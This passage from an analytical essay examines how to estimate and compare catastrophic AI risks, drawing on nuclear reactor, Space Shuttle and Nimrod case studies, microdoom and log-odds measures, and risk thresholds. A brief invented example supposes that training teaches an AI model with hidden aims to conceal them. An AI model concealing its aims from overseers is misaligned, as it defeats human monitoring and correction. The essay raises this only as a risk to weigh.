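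He grants that people should hold probabilities about AI less firmly than those about politics. He adds that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, so anyone who finds that absurd must know something relevant, such as how rarely technologies destroy the world. That inference seems right, but the 50% depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. Someone who treated three outcomes as equally likely (AI destroys the world, does lesser harm or does no harm) would say one in three.

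Forecasters' calibration is good evidence that some people can give meaningful probabilities without frequencies. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because their record comes from questions that resolved within a few years. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on such questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

### Ranges that show ignorance

Giving a probability as a range can show how much its author doesn't know, which a single number hides. Lohn explains one method with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the others. At least one side has a star and as many as four could, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. A single estimate of 1/3, based on the three visible sides, would leave out that range. Lohn calls the lower figure the Belief in a star and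 the higher one its Plausibility, and the gap between them measures how much the person doesn't know.

For AI, an expert would divide 100% among evidence that a catastrophe will happen, evidence that it won't, and ignorance. One expert might answer 25%, 75% and 0%, and another 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. Lohn calculates the probability of catastrophe by comparing only the first two figures, so both experts get 25%. A policymaker who heard only "25%" would not know that the first expert has a definite view, while the second knows almost nothing and regards any probability from 0.1% to 99.7% as compatible with the evidence.

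The method's results depend on the rule used to combine experts' estimates. Suppose two independent experts admit no ignorance and put the evidence for catastrophe at 15% and 20%. One standard rule gives a combined figure of 4.2%, while another treats their disagreement as ignorance and gives a range from 3% to 32%. Lohn accepts that such differences are an important shortcoming, and that using Belief and Plausibility is still an attempt to "quantify the unknowable". A range can also represent the uncertainty accurately but be too wide to help anyone decide. In the $1 billion rule example, the range settles the decision only if it is entirely above or entirely below one in a thousand.

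### The chance that the argument is wrong

Sometimes an argument does produce a precise and very small probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why even a careful reader shouldn't take that figure as the risk. The argument gives the chance of catastrophe on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the total risk is

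P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The second term is the risk that comes from being wrong. Suppose an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. It has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1%. The total is

(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000101,

or about one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times the figure in the argument, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. The table shows what would reduce it.

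| Change to the example | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | about 1 in 10,000 |
| The argument's own figure falls to one in a billion | about 1 in 10,000 |
| The chance of a flaw falls from 1% to 0.5% | about 1 in 20,000 |
| A second argument reaches the same figure, with an independent 1% chance of a flaw | about 1 in 500,000 |
| The same, but half of each argument's 1% comes from a shared flaw | about 1 in 20,000 |

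Cutting the argument's figure a thousandfold achieves almost nothing, so a safeguard that only improves the calculation inside the argument barely lowers the total. A second argument helps enormously if it is independent. (The last two rows assume a 1% risk if both arguments are flawed.)

Even careful arguments can be flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many errors never lead to a retraction. An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory, or in its calculations. In 1954, American scientists preparing a nuclear test understood the underlying physics well and knew that the stakes were high, but their model left out a reaction that produced most of the energy. The test yielded 15 megatons instead of the four to eight they expected.

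The main example is particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One analysis for a collider at Brookhaven in the United States put the risk of one such disaster below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of being wrong. Five years after the collider started running, two researchers found a flaw. The analysis had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only observe a planet that had survived. The researchers corrected for this and still found a very low risk, below one in a trillion per year.

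The later Large Hadron Collider raised the same issue with smaller numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist put the chance of it causing a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. A figure that small adds almost nothing to the total risk, which depends almost entirely on the chance that the estimate is mistaken and what would follow if it were.

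The hardest quantity to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it was for the collider, and Narayanan and Kapoor complain about the same ignorance. The formula can't remove that ignorance, but it shows that a very low figure needs support from outside the argument that produced it.

For AI, the formula most weakens claims that the risk is extremely low. An estimate of one in a million can't fall by much, but it could rise a lot if the argument behind it is flawed. The objection that a mistake could just as easily mean the risk is lower than stated is fair for moderate estimates. If an argument puts the risk at 10%, a 1% chance of a flaw hardly changes the total in either direction.

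Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to themselves. In their example, it raises a stated risk of one in a billion to one in a million. Even a reader who thinks there is a 90% chance that they are wrong should estimate the risk at about one in ten million, a hundred times the original figure.

### Nuclear reactors when they were new

In March 1972, the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen proposed calculating the chance of a major reactor accident from the failure rates of a plant's components. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the US Atomic Energy Commission, found this persuasive but wondered whether they should dare to try it before they knew how.

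The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the project and published the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. The study put the chance of a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way (one in 100,000 to one in 4,000). American commercial reactors of this type had then run for a combined total of only about 200 years, without a core melt. The Executive Summary concluded that non-nuclear accidents were about 10,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to kill large numbers of people.

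Critics attacked the study, and the NRC asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed with an interviewer that the findings might be right but impossible to check.

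The study's estimate of the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail depended heavily on an arbitrary choice. The chance was one in a trillion if the rods failed independently, and one in a million if one failure in a hundred had a cause that disabled all three. The study took the geometric mean of these two figures, one in a billion. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this choice "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher.

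They nevertheless defended the method. They accepted subjective probabilities from engineers with relevant experience, comparing them to racetrack odds, which match the results well over time. They worried most about judgements on events nobody had experience of, such as the failure of a reactor's pressure vessel. They thought the study ranked the routes to an accident much better than it estimated the total risk. The study had found that a faulty arrangement of valves was the main contributor to core melts in one type of reactor, and operators had already dealt with it.

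Whatever the accuracy of its overall estimate, the study also correctly identified small coolant leaks and human error as important dangers. The reviewers complained in September 1978 that the NRC's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect this. Six months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let coolant escape, the operators misread the situation, and about half the core melted.

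By then the NRC had withdrawn any endorsement of the Executive Summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, in a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). Lewis had told the commission that the summary was written as a public statement that reactors were safe. The NRC still let its staff use the study's figures to compare alternative designs, provided they took the criticisms into account.

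### Comparing the prediction with the accidents

The nuclear industry thought the study was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high, though it agreed that the error bars were much too narrow. *WASH-1400* (1981), named after the study's report number, compares the study's predictions with operating experience. It cites an Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) report which concluded that the error bounds were perhaps too narrow but not necessarily "greatly understated" as Lewis's panel had claimed.

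Later accidents cast doubt on the view that the study was too pessimistic, at least for the world's reactors as a whole. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three or five core-damage events, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima are counted together or separately. Other counts cover different accidents and periods. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* lists three significant accidents at power plants, while Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* includes many early and experimental reactors.

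| Source | Accidents | Reactor-years | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC's 1975 prediction | – | – | 20,000 (range 4,000 to 100,000) |
| *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* | 3 to 5 | 10,000 to 15,000 | 2,000 to 5,000 |
| World Nuclear Association | 3 | over 20,000 | about 7,000 |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | about 19,000 | 1,900 |

If the estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years were right for all these reactors, 15,000 reactor-years would produce 0.75 core melts on average, with only about a 4% chance of three or more. The pessimistic end of the study's range, one in 4,000, fits the record better, since it would produce between three and four on average.

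This test is imperfect because the study examined two American reactors in detail, while the record includes very different designs, such as Chernobyl's. The observed rate also varies more than threefold depending on what people count, so the reference-class problem persists after 70 years of experience.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that statistical studies almost universally find that the nuclear industry's risk models dramatically underestimate accidents. In *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) attribute a bias toward underestimation to the models' assumptions, which cannot account for links between whatever starts an accident and the systems meant to stop it.

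In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues studied near-accidents mainly at Western reactors and found major improvements since Three Mile Island. Their estimate of the recent rate of core damage is close to the risk models' predictions. The agreement is encouraging, but it isn't a fully independent check because their method borrows elements of those models.

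Nuclear engineers learned to estimate the risk of accidents better from thousands of reactor-years of data, many near misses and several melted cores. A developer of a system that could cause an irreversible catastrophe can't plan to learn the size of the risk that way.

### The Space Shuttle

*Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, on the shuttle programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people aboard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher risk estimates and managers the lower ones. Feynman observed that at one in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

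Part of the disagreement was about the reference class. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 might be fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below one in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people, and that a vehicle with a crew had to be far more reliable. Having a crew was a good reason to take more care, but it didn't show that the care had made the shuttle a thousand times safer.

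By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. The engineers' estimate of one in 100 fits the record well. But even 135 flights leave the risk quite uncertain. If it was the same on every flight, two losses are compatible with a risk per flight anywhere from about one in 550 to one in 19.

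The risk changed over time. Around 2010, NASA analysts used their latest risk model and 30 years of experience to estimate the risk at each stage. They put the chance of losing the crew and vehicle at about one in ten on the early flights and one in 90 by the end. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and it fell substantially only after the two accidents exposed them.

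The retrospective figures are estimates too. If the risk of a loss had been one in ten per flight, NASA would have had an 8% chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger* without one, so either it was lucky or the figure is somewhat too high. The figures are still a reason for caution about inferring safety from a short run of successes. By the rule of three, 24 safe flights are consistent with a risk as high as about one in eight.

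Feynman suggested managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to protect its funding. He also thought they might have sincerely believed their figure, which would have meant they weren't communicating with their own engineers. Either way, an outsider would have done better to ask which estimates came from people who worked on the engines than to average them all.

### A safety case without such numbers

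Safety arguments made in words instead of probabilities can fail in the same way. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. The aerospace company BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, which relied on broad categories of likelihood rather than a calculated chance of losing an aircraft.

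In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the key dangers. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but presented the work as complete. Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have been the best chance to prevent the accident.

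He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. People therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. The record was also less relevant than it looked, because engineers had added the air-to-air refuelling equipment after the original design.

The Nimrod's safety case, the shuttle managers' figure and the NRC's Executive Summary were all more reassuring than the evidence justified, and reassurance suited the organisations that produced them. Leaving out the numbers didn't remove that incentive. It may have made the mistake harder to spot, because Feynman could show with a line of arithmetic that one in 100,000 was absurd, but a critic can't check "safe anyway" that way. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to focus attention on what could go wrong. Greenblatt's argument for risk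 reports has a similar aim.

### Which claims the objection damages most

The objection is strongest against claims about the level of a risk, especially the claim that a risk is very low. The Reactor Safety Study had failure rates for pumps and valves, and the shuttle managers had the record of earlier rockets. The study's overall estimate was still off by a factor of several, and the managers' estimate by a factor of about a thousand. Developers of advanced AI have less evidence to use, because a neural network has no parts with known failure rates and each new model can do things the last one couldn't.

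Claims of low risk are open to the same doubt as claims of high risk. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who cite a high risk to justify restrictions. But a company that cites a "very low" risk to justify deploying a model also asks other people to bear the consequences if it is wrong, and it has no better reference class. Under the flawed-argument formula, the company's claim is harder to support, because a small chance that its argument is flawed can outweigh the very small risk it estimates.

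A risk model can compare two designs correctly even when its estimate for each is wrong. Suppose a model puts the yearly chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 for one reactor design and 1 in 40,000 for another. If it understates both risks tenfold, the second design still has half the risk of the first. But if it omits a cause of accidents, as risk models for AI omit some scenarios, the second design's advantage may be a much smaller share of the total risk. The order could even reverse if the missing cause affected the second design more. The NRC's 1979 decision to keep the comparisons and drop the total was therefore reasonable, provided that the analyses of the two designs had similar gaps.

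Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that claims about a safety measure changing the odds also lack a clear baseline when they concern AI. We can easily say what an asteroid would do if nobody intervened, but AI companies try to make their products controllable and reliable anyway. This is a serious problem for a claim that a law or research programme cuts the chance of extinction by some amount, but much less of one for an experiment, in which researchers create the baseline by leaving one copy of a model untreated.

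The objection therefore only slightly weakens claims about a measured change in a model's failures, but it becomes stronger as a developer extends that result to catastrophes nobody has observed. Ranking two safeguards tested on the same system requires the least evidence, since the developer doesn't need to know the total risk or the exact size of the gain. Even then, the test has to capture the ways the safeguards would fail in real use.

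## Comparing proposals and deciding whether an improvement is enough

Researchers can compare two safeguards by testing both on the same system. But a funder or government may have to choose between a training method, a law and a delay. No single test covers all three, so comparing them requires a common unit for what each would achieve.

### Points, microdooms and log-odds

The most direct way to compare proposals is by how many percentage points each lowers the chance of catastrophe. Single projects have small effects, so some people count in microdooms instead. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* defines a microdoom as a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so lowering the risk from 20% to 19% averts 10,000 of them. The essay uses three deliberately simple models to estimate how many microdooms one more person averts by spending a career on AI safety.

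| Model | Main assumption | Microdooms per career |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 points, but each adds less than the last | 49 |
| Unequal impact | 350 people cut the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90% of this | 31 for the median person, 286 on average |
| Steady growth | Going from 350 people to 10,000 cuts the risk by 10 points | 10 |

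All three models assume that safety work removes 10 or 20 points of risk, and only divide that total among the people doing the work. If the 350 people in the second model cut the risk by just a tenth of a point, its figures would be a hundred times lower. The first model's figure of 49 fits a field of about 350 people. In a field of 3,500, one more person would avert about five.

The essay also converts microdooms into money. Averting one microdoom saves, in expectation, 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, which is worth $40 million at $5,000 per life saved. One commenter objected to comparing this with the record of global health charities, which have much better feedback for correcting their estimates. The objection seems right, since nobody can count afterwards how many microdooms a project averted.

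Another commenter pointed out that microdooms measure total risk, so the number a project averts depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose the risk is 10% per decade, and a project lowers it to 9% for this decade only. If the danger ends with this decade, the project averts 10,000 microdooms. If it lasts ten decades, the project averts about 3,900, because a catastrophe avoided this decade may still happen in a later one. If it lasts a hundred decades, the project averts less than one.

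In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI proposed measuring a project by how much it raises the log-odds of humanity surviving advanced AI, which he thought it almost certainly would not. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech adapted from his post, gives the example of doubling the chance of survival "from approximately 0% to still approximately 0%". That adds almost no percentage points but about one unit of log-odds in base 2.

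The reason for using log-odds is a particular picture of success. Suppose humanity survives if the quality of its safety work, x, exceeds some unknown level. If the chance of success follows a logistic curve, it is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − t)/s)),

where t is the quality that gives an even chance and s measures how uncertain the required level is. The natural logarithm of the odds is then (x − t)/s, so each unit of quality adds 1/s wherever t lies. An optimist and a pessimist who disagree about t can still agree on how much a project contributes. With a bell curve in place of the logistic one, the same project would add more log-odds far from an even chance than near one, and they would disagree again.

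Averaging log-odds can mislead someone who is unsure how likely humanity is to survive. Imagine a pessimist who is 90% confident that the chance of survival is 0.1% and otherwise thinks it is 50%. One project would double the odds of survival only if the 0.1% figure is right, and another would double them only if the 50% figure is right. Counting each doubling as one unit of log-odds, the first project adds 0.9 units on average and the second adds 0.1. But the first raises the overall chance of survival by about 0.09 percentage points and the second by about 1.7, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should choose the second. The pessimist should average the probabilities over the two cases before converting to log-odds.

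*Success without dignity* argues, in reply to Yudkowsky, that there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows. A pessimist who gives that view even modest weight should look for projects that would help if it is true.

### Six weeks or two to three days

Improvement can also be measured in time, since a delay gives people longer to prepare. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. The announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

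Lifland (2026) gives a very different figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is probably a slight underestimate.

Both figures can be right because they have different baselines. Six weeks is the change to Anthropic's own schedule, which is what matters in a race with other companies, while two to three days is the change in when dangerous capabilities arrive. The January run can use whatever Anthropic's researchers learn during the delay.

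A shorter pause can achieve more if it affects research. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. If it kept doing this as AI took over more of AI research, the forecasting model predicts a median delay of about two weeks to full automation of that research and four weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Dario Amodei recommends, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. That forecast generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

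To compare days of delay with other proposals, we also have to convert them into risk. Suppose each extra year before dangerous capabilities arrive would lower the risk by five percentage points. Two and a half days would then avert about 340 microdooms, and an actual six-week postponement would avert about 5,750. The five-point figure is invented, and estimates of the real one would vary at least as much as estimates of the delay.

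Besides postponing capabilities, Anthropic wanted to use the delay to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. If those efforts succeed, they could matter more than either number of days. A fair evaluation would compare the model Anthropic trains in January with the one it would have trained in November, but the November model won't exist.

### When a ranking is sounder than its levels

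If two proposals have the same baseline, percentage points and log-odds rank them in the same order under any one theory of the risk, because both measures improve whenever the remaining risk falls. People who disagree about the theory can still agree on the ranking. The next table uses invented figures for the chance of catastrophe to compare a yearly outside audit of an AI company with auditors who work inside the company all year.

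| How hard alignment turns out to be | No audit | Yearly audit | Auditors inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Hard | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| Very hard | 60% | 58% | 55% |

The risk with auditors inside the company could be anywhere from 0.7% to 55%, so no one could state it with confidence. But this option has a lower risk than the other in every row. The overall risk is an average of the rows, weighted by how likely each one is, so this option also has the lower overall risk, whatever the weights. A government can therefore rank the two proposals without deciding how hard alignment is.

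As with the reactor designs, a missing row could reverse the order. For example, the comparison might leave out the risk that auditors with wide access make the model easier to steal. The better option may also cost more, and then the government needs to know how large the gain is as well as which option is better.

The ranking fails in the second table, which also uses invented figures. In this example, a developer can either train a model against known failures or spend the money on monitoring it.

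| Main source of danger | Neither | Training | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless mistakes | 10% | 4% | 7% |
| Hidden aims | 30% | 33% | 24% |

Training is better by three points if carelessness is the main danger, but worse by nine if the model has hidden aims, because it teaches the model to conceal them. If p is the probability that carelessness is the main danger, training is the better choice only when 3p > 9(1 − p), or p > 75%. People who can't agree on p may still agree on whether it is above 75%. If they can't, the next step is to test whether the training hides failures.

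### Asking people and models to choose

Researchers usually have to choose between ideas before anyone has tested them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well AI models can make this choice in AI safety research. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 research proposals and recruited ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

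At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher shared that preference only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only revised judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. For the final test, they also required the scores to differ by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer on these pairs 77% of the time. A stricter comparison, possible for only 50 of the pairs, gave 83%.

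Claude Fable 5 was the best model tested, at 60%. Chance could explain the scores of all the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it scored only about 25% on the other 18. On those pairs, the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to.

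The 77% applies only to clear cases, because Baig and colleagues removed the pairs that divided people most. For an ordinary pair of proposals, the 53% is a better guide. Agreement that low makes one researcher's preference weak evidence, but not necessarily worthless. If every pair had a right answer and each researcher independently found it 62% of the time, two researchers would agree on about 53% of pairs (0.62² + 0.38²).

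Recordings of the discussions help explain the disagreements. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. More time would fix many of these, since the researchers had only 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussion. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Other disagreements would probably remain even with more time. In 23% of cases the researchers expected different results, for instance about how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success.

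More fundamentally, TASTE counts as correct whichever proposal an experienced researcher preferred. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which one made AI safer. A model that scored 100% would be an excellent substitute for those ten researchers, but it would also share any blind spots they have.

### Improvement when the remaining risk is large

The best of several proposals may still leave a large risk, and people disagree about whether anyone should go ahead in that case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends building advanced AI by comparing the risk with what it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. He writes that by building it carefully and setting an example for competitors, "we could reduce the overall risk from AI" below that level. He thinks a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI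 first. He also aims for a low absolute level of risk, since he believes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small".

*You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety* values humanity's survival at $1 quadrillion or more, so lowering the chance of extinction by even a tenth of a percentage point would be worth at least $1 trillion. The value is the same whether the chance falls from 0.1% to zero or from 50% to 49.9%. This is a good argument for funding safety work, but not for building the system that creates the risk.

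Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks improvement isn't enough. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says Amodei's first proposals would slow the car to 50 km/h, but "You need to stop the car!" After Anthropic announced its 14-day waiting period, Häggström decided that 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50. The comparison is fair if the driver can't see the edge in time at any speed, but if warnings appear shortly before the edge, a slower car has a better chance of stopping.

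Others who reject improvement as the standard state the conditions under which development could continue. Lifland wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI "until we know with high confidence how to build those AIs safely". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose an international agreement to halt dangerous advances until "AI development can proceed without these risks". Taken literally, the MIRI standard is close to a guarantee, which few technologies could meet.

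Much of this disagreement is about which alternatives exist. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so this probably requires an international deal. But if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. Lifland would then also be choosing the least bad available option. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, because they would help whether Lifland or Amodei is right about a pause.

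An improvement can also make people more willing to deploy a system, which can raise the overall risk. Suppose a company has a 40% chance of deploying a system that carries a 20% risk of disaster. The overall risk is 8%. A new safeguard cuts the system's risk to 10%, and this reassures the company so much that its chance of deploying rises to 90%. The overall risk is now 9%, even though the safeguard works as its designers claimed.

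If g is the chance that a company goes ahead with deployment and r is the risk if it does, the overall risk is g × r. A safeguard that halves r lowers the overall risk unless it at least doubles g. If the company was certain to deploy anyway, g can't rise, so any real reduction in r is a gain. The case for welcoming any improvement depends heavily on the premise that development will continue regardless. That premise is more convincing for an outside researcher, who can't stop the company, than for the company itself, which is partly predicting its own decisions.

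Amodei would reply that other companies and countries would continue without Anthropic. That may well be true, but he also acknowledges that a leading company speeds up the whole field, so Anthropic's existence could help or hurt. He points to Anthropic's record as support for the strategy, but nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei does say that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince it.

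### Thresholds and the burden of proof

A risk threshold is a level of risk above which an activity should not proceed. Companies or governments can set one before they know which system it will stop, when they have less reason to weaken it. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a meeting of experts in Oxford, describes a scale that might run from "acceptable" through "risky" and "dangerous" to "unacceptable", with required precautions at each step. A system's place on the scale depends on both the likelihood and the severity of harm. In the paper's illustration, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm and a 5% chance of serious harm might not. If no precaution reduces a system's risk to an acceptable level, the company should not deploy it.

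Caputo and colleagues note that choosing the numbers is a political question, which is left to the AI companies when there is no regulation. The public bears the combined risk from all the companies. If five companies each keep to a threshold of 1% and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster could be as high as 4.9%. Caputo and colleagues think that a system's benefits could justify some extra risk, but that nobody can yet measure those benefits well enough to compare them with the risk.

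*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of risk are too unreliable to decide each case. A capability threshold describes something testers can look for, such as whether a model can guide a novice through making a virus. Suppose society will accept at most a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster per year, and a risk model puts the chance at one in 1,000 once an AI without safeguards has that ability. The company then needs safeguards that remove at least 90% of the risk before it releases such an AI.

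Testing for an ability is much easier than estimating the chance of a disaster. But if the risk model behind a capability threshold is wrong by a factor of ten, the threshold will be wrong too, and fewer people will notice because it is no longer stated as a probability. Caputo and colleagues add that a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds, and that these thresholds could guide decisions more directly as risk estimates improve.

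The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to define in advance how they will judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable. They normally do this with measurable tiers based at least on capabilities, including one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty, and may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, so an improvement alone isn't enough. But signatories propose the acceptable level themselves, and Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term.

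In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show it has adequate safeguards before passing each one. Such a rule needs an agreed way to measure ability and a decision about what counts as adequate.

Amodei's version, which Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, would block models that reach certain capabilities "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Such improvements might only keep pace with the new danger, whereas "adequate" safeguards have to bring the risk down to some level. If a model could do ten times as much harm and its safeguards let a tenth as much through, the risk would be the same as before, however high that was. Amodei separately wants the government to be able to block models that pose an "unacceptable risk",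 a standard based on the level of risk.

Lifland disagrees with relying on such thresholds now and prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. A regulator can check a cap without judging whether safeguards are adequate. Given the state of risk assessment, Lifland expects that using thresholds would unavoidably involve disputed judgement calls. Lifland still thinks the government should be able to block a model, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves.

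When the evidence is this uncertain, the decision often depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the threshold is a 1% risk, and credible estimates for a new system run from 0.1% to 10%. If the developer has to show that the risk is below the threshold, it can't, and the system stays switched off. If a regulator has to show that the risk is above the threshold, it can't either, and the developer goes ahead. A safeguard that halves every estimate would lower the range to 0.05% to 5%. That range still includes 1%, so neither decision would change, even though everyone agrees that the odds have improved. A developer with the burden of proof would get permission only by bringing the highest credible estimate below 1%, either with a much stronger safeguard or with evidence that rules out the worst cases.

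Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes sense when the harm would be irreversible and would fall mostly on other people, since the developer knows the system best and can pay for the missing evidence. But a safe system may then stay unused for years because nobody can prove it is safe, and a careful developer may fall behind a competitor that isn't subject to any such rule. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is a serious objection to a rule that covers one country, but a much weaker objection to an agreement that all the leading countries can enforce.
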